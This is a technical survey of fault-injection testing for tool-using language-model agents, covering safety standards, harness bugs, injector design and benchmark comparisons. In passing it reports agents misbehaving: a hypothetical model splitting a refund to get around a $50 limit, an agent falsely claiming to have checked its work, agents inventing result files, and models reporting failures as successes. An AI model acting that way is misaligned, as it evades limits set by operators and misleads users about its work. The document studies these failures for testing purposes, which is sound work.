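Chaos engineering and lineage-driven injection work well together because the lineage method chooses the faults and a chaos experiment measures their effect. But the lineage method depends on knowing the alternative routes, and Netflix's records of successful requests showed which services had taken part but not which fallbacks would have replaced them. Agents make this harder because the model can improvise a route that appears in no earlier run. If the refund tool fails, the agent might issue a travel voucher, which the airline may or may not permit. A successful run is still a good source of single faults to inject, because it contains every tool result the agent relied on.

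### What safety standards require

Testing of this kind is part of getting aviation software approved. DO-178C (2011), the standard that aviation authorities accept for software on aircraft, calls for both normal-range and robustness test cases. The robustness cases include invalid values, start-up under abnormal conditions, corrupted data from other systems, tasks that overrun their time limit, and attempts to force state changes that the requirements forbid. If a software failure could affect the aircraft's safety, developers have to show that the software is robust against the high-level requirements and, at all but the lowest of the safety levels this covers, against the detailed requirements too.

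This list would translate quite well to the airline's agent. A tester could return a garbled booking, start a conversation with a tool missing, let a call time out, or ask for a refund on a booking the airline has already refunded. However, DO-178C does not prescribe tests for language-model agents. It assumes that developers have written detailed requirements and can trace the code back to them. They can do that for the harness, but not for the model's improvised responses.

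ISO 26262 (2018), which covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, bases its recommendations on risk. Developers assign each hazard an integrity level from A to D, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. For tests of individual software units, the standard recommends fault injection at levels A to C and highly recommends it at level D. For tests of units working together, it highly recommends fault injection at levels C and D. Developers can use another method if they justify it suitably. The standard does not specifically address tool-using agents, but grading tests by risk is easy to apply to them. For example, an agent that can issue refunds needs more fault injection than one that can only look up departure times.

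ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, but a car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers those cases, such as a camera that fails to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, test known hazardous scenarios, and gather evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. An agent can also fail with no broken component, as when a refund tool correctly enforces its $50 limit but the model splits a $60 refund into two payments to get around it. ISO 21448 is for road vehicles, so it prescribes no test for this, but it shows why a list of component faults would be incomplete.

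UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, is closer to agents because it covers systems that act without a human operator. Zizyte and colleagues report that it requires both fault injection and runtime monitoring but does not require developers to use them together. They recommend combining the two because monitoring can reveal whether the safety goals still hold after a fault. UL 4600 was written for products such as self-driving vehicles and contains no set of tests for a model that calls software tools.

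These standards specify how developers should work partly because testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, an airline relying on operation alone would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Nobody has set a comparable target for customer-service agents, and most wouldn't need one so strict. But a few hundred test runs without a failure are weak evidence about rare failures, so the choice of faults matters more than the number of runs.

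### Standards and law for AI

The international standards on AI robustness mostly concern the model, not the tools around it. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, the type of program that underlies language models. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers the formal methods, which use mathematical proof. A developer might prove, for example, that a network gives an image the same label for any change in brightness within a set range. Neither document prescribes a test in which an agent's tool times out or a write only partly succeeds. Such proofs would be hard to apply there, because no obvious mathematical range contains all the ways a tool call, such as issuing a refund, can go wrong.

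ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) explains how to apply the general software-testing standards, the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, to AI systems. It gives an agent's developers a process for planning tests according to risk, but they still have to choose which faults to test and decide what counts as a pass.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes robustness a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The airline's rebooking agent would probably fall outside this group. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible means. This wording covers a broken tool well, but it sets a goal without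 prescribing a test. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and lets the provider choose ones that suit the system's purpose.

Article 15 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to no later than December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. One reason was that the *harmonised standards* were late. These European standards turn the Act's goals into technical requirements, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, with robustness among the subjects. The presumption applies only after the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

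The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks organisations to show that a system can "fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. That is close to a safe stop, but the framework does not specify which failures to cause or how to score the result. In February 2026 NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose early work concentrated on security and on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act. That work is relevant when a refund request might come from an impostor, but it doesn't provide a test of how an agent handles a genuine request when the refund tool is broken.

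## Errors in the program code around the model

The harness often breaks, so engineers have good reason to test it as carefully as any other program. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, sorted 3,864 bug reports about three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) by root cause. They traced 21.4% to connections with outside services, 15.9% to configuration and only 10% to the model's behaviour. The model's true share is probably higher, because users rarely file a bug report when a model gives a bad answer.

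### From the model's reply to a tool call

The harness turns a model's reply into action in four steps. It *parses* the reply to find any tool call. It *validates* the call by checking that the tool exists and the arguments make sense. It *dispatches* the call by running the tool. Then it updates its *state*, including the conversation record that the model will read next.

Parsing goes wrong when a reply differs slightly from the format the programmer expected. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a parser written for replies in which every item takes up exactly three lines. The model occasionally left out a line, which misaligned every later item.

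*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug caused by missing validation in CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents. The model called a tool for asking another agent a question but did not name the agent. The harness used an empty value for the name and ran the tool anyway. The user got the message "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'".

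Dispatch can distort a correct request. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, lists several examples. In one, the model's output was a request to scroll down by five clicks of the mouse wheel, and the harness scrolled up by 600.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a state-update bug in ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects tool faults. When a model put several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but stored the whole reply, so the conversation looked as if all the calls had run. If the airline's agent had this bug and the model requested the flight change and then the refund in one reply, the customer would get her new flight, but the model would later read a refund request that had never reached the payment service.

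### From a tool's error to the model's next prompt

When a tool fails, the harness can catch the error, retry the call, shorten the error message, pass it to the model, or discard the error and continue.

Catching an error is of little use if the clean-up is incomplete. In one Codex bug that Chen and colleagues examined, the harness stopped a command that had run past its time limit. But the command had started another process, which kept the output channel open. The harness waited for the channel to close, so the agent appeared to the user to be still working.

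Retry code has the bugs that Stoica and colleagues catalogued in other software. Code that shortens text can remove information the model needs. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a comparison of harnesses, inspected 237 runs of one pairing of model and harness. In 38 runs, a notice about shortened text replaced a tool's result before the model had seen it. One model kept rereading small pieces of source code and did not start writing its fix until its 46th request.

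Even a harness that passes errors on faithfully may receive little information about them. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, caused 21 failures on ten tool servers that use Model Context Protocol, for example by calling tools that did not exist. The machine-readable fields in the responses marked 18 of these as failures, but a program would mistake the other three for successes unless it interpreted the text. The fields never gave a specific cause or showed whether the call was safe to repeat. The text usually named the cause, so a harness must often interpret the wording to decide whether to retry or give up. Mehan avoided causing outages or half-finished writes, where information about safe retries matters most.

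When the code around a model hides an error, the model can give the user a false report. In the personal-assistant agent that Wu runs, a logging bug saved an error page into a cache as if it were data. The model read the cache and sent the user an analysis of an invented "Hugging Face platform crisis". Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents that had raised no alarm. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none of them, and about 70% were found when a person looked at the output. Because Wu selected incidents of this kind, they do not show what share of all failures raise no alarm.

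### Bugs that depend on what the model writes

Some harness bugs appear only when the model replies in a particular way. Chen and colleagues looked for such bugs in 32,373 issue reports about Codex, Gemini CLI, CrewAI and LangChain, another toolkit for building agents. They filtered out reports that did not describe a bug, could not involve a call to the model or had little discussion. They read the remaining 3,037 by hand and found 255 (8.4%) in which the failure depended on a specific reply.

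| What the user experienced | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error: a plausible but wrong result with no warning | 108 | 42% |
| Crash, or a session that could not continue | 71 | 28% |
| An error message in place of normal output | 34 | 13% |
| Retry loop | 33 | 13% |
| Hang | 9 | 4% |

In one silent error, the harness shortened the conversation to a summary after Codex had edited several files. The summary left out the edits, so Codex drew up a new plan as if it had just started. In another, the agent said it had checked its work in a browser, although the user had never given it the tools to do so and the harness had no record of a call to them.

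Chen and colleagues also sorted the reports by what the model had done to trigger the bug. Most often it had ignored an instruction (67 reports), given a tool an unexpected argument (62) or used a format that did not match the parser's template (49). The rest involved valid actions that the harness could not handle properly (23), made-up statements (20), empty replies (12), too much accumulated text (11) and nonexistent tools or argument names (11).

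The effect of an unexpected argument depended largely on the harness. In LangChain, 11 of 12 cases ended in a crash, because the toolkit often lets the underlying exception through. CrewAI showed the user a raw error in five of seven cases. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model and lets it try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops.

One of those loops began when the model tried to replace text that did not exactly match anything in the file. The tool reported no match, so the model reread the file and sent another edit with the same problem. This continued until it reached the limit on attempts or the user closed the session. Returning the error was reasonable, but the harness also has to detect when repeated attempts are making no progress. That is easy if the calls are identical and harder if the model changes a few words each time.

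These are counts of reports, so they do not show how often each problem occurs. Silent errors are probably undercounted, because somebody has to spot one before reporting it. It is also debatable how many of them are harness bugs. In 54 of the 108, the model ignored an instruction, and in another 18 it made something up. When a user proposed that Codex check whether a file had changed before overwriting it, a developer answered, "This needs to be addressed at the model level." Across all 255 reports, developers merged a change to the harness in 62 cases and attributed the problem to the model in 39. In most of the others, they took no clear position.

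A broader study, *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), found many more crashes. It analysed 1,268 posts and code snippets about bugs in agents, mostly from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Crashes accounted for 60.6% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 47% of those on the code-hosting site GitHub, while silent failures accounted for 1.6% and 5.6%. The difference between the studies is partly due to definitions, because *When Agents Fail* counted incorrect output separately, but including it raises the silent-failure totals only to about 18% and 21%. Logic errors were the most common type of bug, and bugs in parsing the model's output made up only 3.6% on Stack Overflow and 0.5% on GitHub.

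The remaining difference probably comes from who was reporting. People who ask for help on Stack Overflow are often still building their agent, and a crash stops them from getting further. This would also explain why, in Chen and colleagues' figures, crashes made up 37 of the 47 reports for LangChain, which developers build with, but only two of the 82 for Codex, a finished product. A team whose agent no longer crashes therefore shouldn't assume it has fixed most of the bugs in the harness.

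### How well developers test the harness

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the developers' own tests in ten widely used open-source agents, concentrating on code that depends on the model's output. They identified this code with a tool that starts at every call to a model and follows the reply through the program. If the code stores part of the reply in a variable, passes it to a function or uses it to choose what to run next, the tool marks the affected code too, continuing until it finds nothing more to mark. On average, the marked code made up 22% of an agent's lines and 32% of its branches, the alternative paths at each decision.

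The existing tests ran an average of 44% of these lines and 41% of these branches. But a test can run a line without checking that it works, so Xiong and colleagues also used *mutation testing*. A tool makes small changes to the code, and the tests run again on each altered version, or mutant. If the airline's harness blocks refunds over $50 with the condition `amount > 50`, a mutant might change this to `amount >= 50`. Tests with refunds of $20 and $60 would pass on both versions. A test that checks that a refund of exactly $50 goes through would fail on the mutant, which testers call killing the mutant.

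The *mutation score*, the share of mutants that the tests kill, averaged 34%. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and about 26% survived even though a test ran the altered code. No test can kill a mutant that behaves exactly like the original program, so a perfect score is rarely possible, but such mutants can't explain scores this low.

| Agent | Main use | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
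|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | Coding | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | General | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | Fixing reported bugs | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | Coding | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing reported bugs | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | Web browsing | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | Code review | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | Research | 11% | 11% | 4% |
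| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5% | 7% | 4% |

Kimi Code shows that thorough testing is feasible. Its developers wrote reusable tools that produce realistic model replies, imitate whole sequences of interaction and stand in for outside servers. OpenClaw's tests also use many stand-ins, but these are less organised, so setting up a new situation is laborious.

Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decisions in code that depends on the model's output and found that error recovery was among the least tested parts. Tests exercised every outcome for only 18% of the decisions about recovering from errors, compared with 38% of those about handling tool calls. Developers often skip tests even when they fix a known bug. In *AgentBug-Smith*, Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026) found that only 47% of the harness bug reports they collected had a fix that came with a test.

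Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for uncovered code. The tool helps the model set up situations that could arise in real use, partly by letting it look up how the agent's components exchange data. In two hours per project, it raised line coverage of the code that depends on model output by an average of 26 percentage points.

HarnessTester also found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new bugs by the time the paper was submitted. Another 11 were in Roo Code, which was not accepting new reports. Generating the tests cost about $82 in total, although people still had to inspect the failures.

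However, it detected only 43 (17%) of 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, even though the researchers told it which functions or classes contained the bugs. The best existing test generators found two.

### The same error in a different place

A harness that shows the model an error must put it somewhere in the conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether the place matters, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Some errors were temporary, so the model should repeat the call. Others named a value to correct, and others, such as a refusal of permission, meant that the model should stop and tell the user.

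The first experiment tested six models. When the harness left a temporary error in the tool's result, five of them retried the call in at most 37% of cases. When the harness instead removed the failed call and restated the error in a note at the end of the user's message, the same five nearly always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors.

Some versions also included a sentence of advice, such as that a retry should succeed. That partly gives the answer away, so those results show how well the models follow advice. Four of the six models did better when the same advice was in a note in the user's message than when it was in the tool's result, and none did significantly worse.

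Removing the failed call made Llama models much less likely to stop when they should. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after an unrecoverable error in 95% of cases when the conversation was left unchanged. When the harness removed the failed call and put a note in the earlier user message, the model stopped in 2% of cases. When the harness kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped in 100% of cases.

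Keeping a failed call in the conversation may also make very small models more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and found that a record of the failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from the text of the call itself, regardless of what the message after it reported.

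Woo and colleagues then built the version with a new user message into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, this change raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. On Loud/Quiet, another benchmark with injected faults, it made no measurable difference. They also gave a coding agent six tasks that depended on a data service and had the service refuse access. Across two models, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new message and in seven of 12 without it. In five of the runs without it, the agent wrote a file of results that it must have made up.

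The 13 models did not include the leading commercial ones, so the effect on those could be much smaller. The software also had to infer the type of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. Bad advice could lead the model to retry a refund that has in fact gone through, and the airline may then pay twice.

### Testing each handler

Yuan and colleagues' method of starting from the error handler and working backwards suits the harness well. For an agent, the test has to check both the state the code leaves behind and the message the model receives.

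1. **List the handlers.** Include every piece of code that catches a tool's error, retries a call, rejects a model's reply, shortens text or substitutes a default value. The toolkit's own handlers belong on the list too, since they may decide whether the model sees an error at all.
2. **Build an input that reaches each one.** Work out which model reply or tool result would trigger the handler, and supply it from a stand-in. Cheng and colleagues allowed stand-ins only for the model and the network, so that the test runs the real harness code. The input must also be one that could really occur. Several of HarnessTester's false alarms came from impossible inputs, such as a tool call without a field that the rest of the program always supplies.
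3. **Check the state.** Look at which tools ran and how often, what the database contains, what the harness saved and whether any process is still running. One HarnessTester test found that Browser Use could leave a secret in its saved history, which was detectable only by reading the file.
4. **Check the message.** Capture the next prompt that the harness would send to the model. It should show what failed, what succeeded and where each result belongs.
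5. **Break the handler on purpose.** If the test still passes, it is not checking anything useful. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months.

For the airline's agent, some of the tests might look like this:

| Handler | Input | Correct state | Correct message to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | A refund request with no amount | No request reaches the payment service | The amount is missing |
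| Dispatch | A flight change and a refund in one reply | Each runs once, or the record shows which did not run | A separate result for each call |
| Retry | A payment service that rejects every attempt as unavailable | Attempts stop at the limit, and no money moves | The refund did not go through |
| Shortening | A conversation that reaches its limit just after a flight change | The new flight is in the database once | The summary includes the change |

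These tests can use a stand-in instead of a live model. The stand-in gives the same reply every time, so running each test once is usually enough unless timing affects the result, and engineers can repeat the whole set whenever they change the code.

For the same reason, the tests can't show how the real model will respond. They also won't catch a made-up statement if the harness has no rule against it, because no handler runs. Testers have to run the real model several times while its tools are failing to find out what it does with a correct message.

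## Injecting tool errors and outages

Testers can study how a real model responds to broken tools by placing a program between the agent and its tools that disrupts some of the calls. In one of two 2026 studies that did this, the agents' scores fell by 60%, while in the other, most models did almost as well with faults as without them. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study injected the faults.

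### How an injector works

An injector can act as a *proxy* that receives the agent's tool calls, passes them on to the real tools and returns the results. Iannillo and colleagues built one called MCP-Injector for tools that use Model Context Protocol. For each call, it observes which tool the agent called and with what arguments, decides whether to inject a fault, forwards the call or interferes with it, and records what it did. Neither the agent nor the tools need any changes.

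A simple injector could look like this:

```
on each tool call:
    note the tool, the arguments and the call's place in the run   # observe
    fault = the fault now active, or a new one from the test plan  # decide
    if fault is "error":                                           # act
        result = error message
    else if fault is "hang":
        result = nothing, ever
    else:
        if fault is "delay": wait 30 seconds
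        result = real_tool(arguments)
        if fault is "wrong data": alter a copy of the result
    log the call, the fault, the real result and the altered one   # record
    end the fault if its time is up
    return the result
```

An injector can return an error without calling the real tool, but to return wrong data it usually calls the tool and alters the result. Testers have to be careful about whether the real call goes through when the tool changes something. If the injector forwarded a refund request and then returned an error, the customer would have her money, but the agent would read that the refund had failed.

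The log is essential because the faults agents encounter can differ from the planned ones. Intermittent faults had 8% of the weight in MCP-Injector's plan but accounted for only 6 of the 1,905 faults it delivered. This was partly because the finished program used a probability differently from the formula behind it, and partly because the typical run had only two tool calls, which gave intermittent faults few chances to appear.

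Testers also need to run the agent through the proxy without injecting faults, to check whether the proxy itself changes the results. MCP-Injector added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to each call and made no statistically significant difference to scores.

### Type, persistence, target and timing

A tester has to make four choices about each fault. For the airline's agent, one test might use these:

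| Choice | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | What does the agent get back? | "Service unavailable" |
| Persistence | How long does the fault last? | Until the run ends |
| Target | Which calls does it affect? | The refund tool only |
| Timing | When does it start? | After the flight change |

Changing one detail of the injected fault can change the correct response. In this example the agent can't pay the refund, so it should report that the flight has moved and the airline still owes the money. If the fault lasted for only one call, the agent should retry the call and finish the task. If the fault also affected the look-up tool from the start, the agent should stop before changing anything.

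The injector in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) spoils the first call that matches a target named for each task, so every run that reaches the target has a fault. The fault's persistence determines what happens to later matching calls. Spoiling calls at random would instead give longer runs more faults on average. With a 20% chance per call, a run of two calls has a 36% chance of at least one fault, and a run of ten calls has an 89% chance.

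Random faults should also be repeatable. MCP-Injector draws from a random sequence fixed by a seed, or starting number, so the same seed and the same calls produce the same faults. But if one agent makes an extra look-up, its later calls may get different faults from another agent's. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of unreliable tools, avoids this by computing each choice from the seed, the task, the tool and the call's position. Two agents can then face the same fault at the same point even if they took different steps to get there.

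### A fault mix taken from bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on public discussions of what had gone wrong with real tools. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 open-source projects that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol, and downloaded up to 200 recent bug reports and proposed code changes from each. After filtering, they had 57,240 discussion threads. They used GPT-4o to sort these by type of failure and persistence, and two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads as a check. Most threads were not about failures, and the mix comes from the 13,824 failures with a clear type and persistence.

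| Fault | What MCP-Injector does | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words in the result | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never responds | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data | 4.0% |
| Delay | Waits 30 seconds before responding | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Alters a character in about one word in twelve | 1.4% |

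Permanent faults made up 91.3% of the mix and transient ones only 0.75%. Real outages are unlikely to be split this unevenly, because someone who hits a two-second outage retries without reporting it, while a tool that fails every time gets a bug report. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the mix as a stress test. The mix reflects how often people reported each kind of failure, not how often tools fail in operation.

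### Agents whose tools stayed broken

They tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran in three harnesses on 25 tasks, such as converting units or searching a museum's collection. Each combination of model, harness and task ran three times without the proxy, three times with the proxy but no faults, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. GPT-4o mini scored each completed run five times against a list of criteria, and the median was the run's final score.

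With the proxy but no faults, the average task-completion score was 8.08 out of 10, and adding faults lowered it to 3.23, a 60% drop. Agents usually still returned an answer, and most of the drop came from those answers being worse. Excluding runs that never finished, which scored zero, the drop was still 57%.

The average understates the effect of a fault because the agent encountered no fault in 55 of the 450 runs that were supposed to have one. In most of those 55 runs, either the agent made no tool call or the intermittent fault assigned to the run never occurred. When those runs are excluded, the drop is 67% instead of 60%.

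The agents tended to treat every failure as temporary. In the written reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model often guessed that it had formatted the request badly and sent a slightly different one. It never worked out whether the fault was permanent. In one run where every tool denied access, the model wrote "perhaps we cannot get data. Could stop" and kept trying until it ran out of turns.

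The faults were also unusually severe. MCP-Injector drew a fault at the first tool call and applied it to all of the agent's tools. Permanent faults, which made up 99.5% of those delivered, affected every later call as well, so in most runs no tool worked properly at any point. In the airline example, the look-up, flight-change and refund tools would all fail before the agent had found the booking.

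When every tool returns an error, the right response is often to say so, but the scoring gave no credit for this. One agent scored zero on every measure after reporting that it could not use its map search and offering to try something else. Another converted units from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The 3.23 therefore includes some safe stops scored as complete failures and some unsupported answers scored as successes.

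### A test that most models pass

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web searches and file handling, and carried out 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. The fault injector made each call fail with probability 0.2.

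| Fault | Share of injected faults |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Server error | 25% |
| Too many requests | 20% |
| Network failure | 15% |
| Incomplete data | 5% |
| Unreadable response | 3% |
| Empty response | 2% |

They measured fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them. This ratio was close to 1 for most models on τ-bench and high on GAIA. They concluded that models handle technical failures well and have more trouble with reworded instructions.

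That conclusion may be too generous, because few of the faults seem to have reached the agents. The paper describes the agent retrying after a fault, but in the published pseudocode the injector makes the retries itself. It tries up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and returns an error only if all three attempts fail. The chance that a call returns a fault to the agent is then

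0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. If the agent repeats the call, the injector draws again, and the new call has a 98% chance of working.

If the experiments followed this pseudocode, even an agent with no ability to handle faults would get a high score. Suppose it fails every task in which it encounters a fault and otherwise does as well as usual. With five tool calls per task, about 90% of runs contain no visible fault (0.979<sup>5</sup>), so the agent's fault robustness is about 0.90. With ten calls, it is about 0.81. Scores near 1 are therefore only weak evidence of good recovery.

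### Why the results differ

Dividing the two scores from MCP-Injector gives a comparable ratio of 0.40, although it is based on marks out of 10 and not on the share of tasks completed. The experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Iannillo and colleagues | Rabanser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two open models | 15 commercial models |
| Calls with a fault | Every call in most runs | About 2%, going by the pseudocode |
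| If the agent calls again | The fault is usually still there | The call usually works |
| Explicit errors and timeouts | 71% explicit errors, plus some calls that never return | 90% |
| Scoring | Marks from a model | Correct answer or final database state |
| Score with faults ÷ score without | 0.40 | Near 1 for most models |

Fault persistence is the best-supported explanation. *When Tools Fail* (2026), the paper behind ToolMaze, tested the same models on transient and permanent faults within a single benchmark. On average, the models recovered from 81% of explicit transient faults but only 38% of explicit permanent ones, and much of that gap must come from persistence. MCP-Injector made recovery harder still by applying each fault to all the tools, whereas in some ToolMaze tasks the agent can use another tool in place of a broken one.

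Quiet faults, which return plausible but wrong data, probably contributed too. In *When Tools Fail*, models recovered from fewer than 20% of permanent quiet faults, compared with 38% of explicit ones. MCP-Injector's mix had more quiet faults than the one Rabanser and colleagues used. But quiet faults can't be the whole explanation, because explicit errors made up most of MCP-Injector's mix.

Model strength is harder to assess, since no model was included in both tests. But Rabanser and colleagues included small models from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and describe the fault scores as uniformly high. If weak and strong models both do well, the test is probably easy, so the results can't show how the stronger models would perform during a lasting outage.

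The type of task clearly mattered in MCP-Injector. Scores fell by 19% for unit conversion, which a model can do from memory, and by 97% for a task about current trends in video games, which needs live data. The effect of scoring probably depends mostly on how long the faults last. Both studies gave little or no credit for a safe stop, which matters little if a second call nearly always works, but matters a lot if the tools are down for the whole run and a safe stop is the best possible result.

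A direct test would run the same models on the same tasks, first with faults that clear after one call and then with faults that last, and would score safe stops separately.

### Whether stronger models remove the problem

Better models may not cope better with broken tools, so they may still need to be tested for this. Iannillo and colleagues claim in their title that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance", but in the paper they limit the claim to the two models they tested, and even that evidence is thin. The larger model kept about the same share of its score under faults as the smaller one, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so there could be a substantial effect in either direction. The larger model also finished fewer of the runs with faults, 91.1% against 95.6%, but about half of this gap was already there without faults.

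The two models did almost equally well when the tools worked. On the runs they finished, the larger one scored 8.37 and the smaller one 8.13. The extra parameters hardly helped with the tasks, so the comparison can't show what happens when a model becomes much more capable.

In ToolMaze, both ordinary task completion and fault tolerance improved with model size across six open models, but each tenfold increase in size raised task completion 3.66 times as much as it raised fault tolerance. Newer models are not always more resilient. In *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), which adds realistic complications to tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet held up best as the complications accumulated, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 declined more steeply than its results on single complications suggested.

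None of this evidence is conclusive for current frontier models. The newest model that Rabanser and colleagues tested came out in May 2026, and all three companies have released stronger ones since. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) is a more recent benchmark of recovery from tool faults. Current models probably handle brief, explicit errors well, because even much older ones usually did.

If a payment service has a lasting outage, no model can pay a refund through it. A stronger model might detect the outage sooner, make fewer pointless calls and give the customer an accurate report.

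### Results by type of fault

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) injected one type of fault at a time to see which did the most harm. The agents handled tasks such as booking flights and processing returns, and a program checked the final state. Each fault type had 80 runs.

| Faults injected | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% |
| Incomplete responses only | 97.5% |
| A mixture | 96.25% |
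| Rate limits only | 93.75% |

A rate limit is a refusal to accept more requests until some time has passed. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage because agents abandon the task instead of retrying. However, the results ranged only from 75 to 79 successes, and chance could easily produce a gap of four runs. The study also used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old. The conclusion is still plausible, because the right response to a rate limit is to wait, and a model can do that only if the harness gives it a way to.

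The same caution applies to Gupta's comparison of two agent designs. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also writes reflections on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. This result gives no reason to expect reflection to help, though the sample is too small to show that it makes recovery less likely.

*Beyond Perfect APIs* found that agents handled errors worse when a tool lacked a feature they needed than when the system behind it failed. Retrying may fix a system failure, but a missing feature requires a workaround. Tests should therefore include errors that call for different responses, because brief outages, however varied, mostly test whether the agent will retry.

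### Training on failures

Developers can also try to teach a model how to recover. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into records of agents using tools and had GPT-5 write recoveries. They then trained four open models on more than 50,000 of these records and gave the models a collection of over 55 example failures to consult while working. When an error occurs, the system finds the most similar example and follows the advice attached to it. For a server error, the advice is to retry with increasingly long waits, then stop and report the error if it persists after three or four attempts. If permission is denied, the advice is to report the problem without retrying.

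For one model, Gemma-3-12B, training raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 61.4%, and adding the examples raised it to 89.68%. The share of failures that the model falsely reported as successes fell from 71% before training to about 17% afterwards.

These figures probably overstate what would happen with real tools. GPT-5 wrote the training data, simulated the tools and graded the results. Its grading guidelines listed the expected recovery strategies, which favours a model trained to produce that kind of response. The paper also reports good results on unfamiliar errors, but the recovery rates match those in the main results, so it is unclear how much evidence they add. Still, an improvement this large suggests that models can learn to handle errors better from examples of failure.

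### Recovery code in the harness

The other option is to handle more of the recovery in ordinary code. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, built a harness that classifies each failure and chooses a response. It retries after a timeout, repairs a badly formed request and replaces out-of-date data. It then checks the result, and a limited budget keeps it from trying forever.

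In 9,000 simulated runs with various fault rates, this harness completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for one that only retried and 70.1% for one with no recovery. Retrying alone provided most of the benefit. The more elaborate harness had its largest advantage when faults were frequent or when it had only one chance to recover, where it completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for retrying alone. In a separate comparison, removing the part that classifies failures lowered its completion rate by almost four percentage points, so choosing the right response seems to help.

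The simulation made retrying look more effective than it would often be in practice. The injector sampled faults again for each attempt, so a retry could clear even a fault that would normally last. Retrying alone succeeded in 73% of runs with outdated data, but the airline's cache refreshes only once a day, so a retry a second later would return the same old fare.

These runs also contained no live language model. In the main experiment that used one, all three methods succeeded in all 30 of their runs, so there was no difference to measure. In a separate comparison with 30 runs on each side, checking results raised the success rate from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of only one run.

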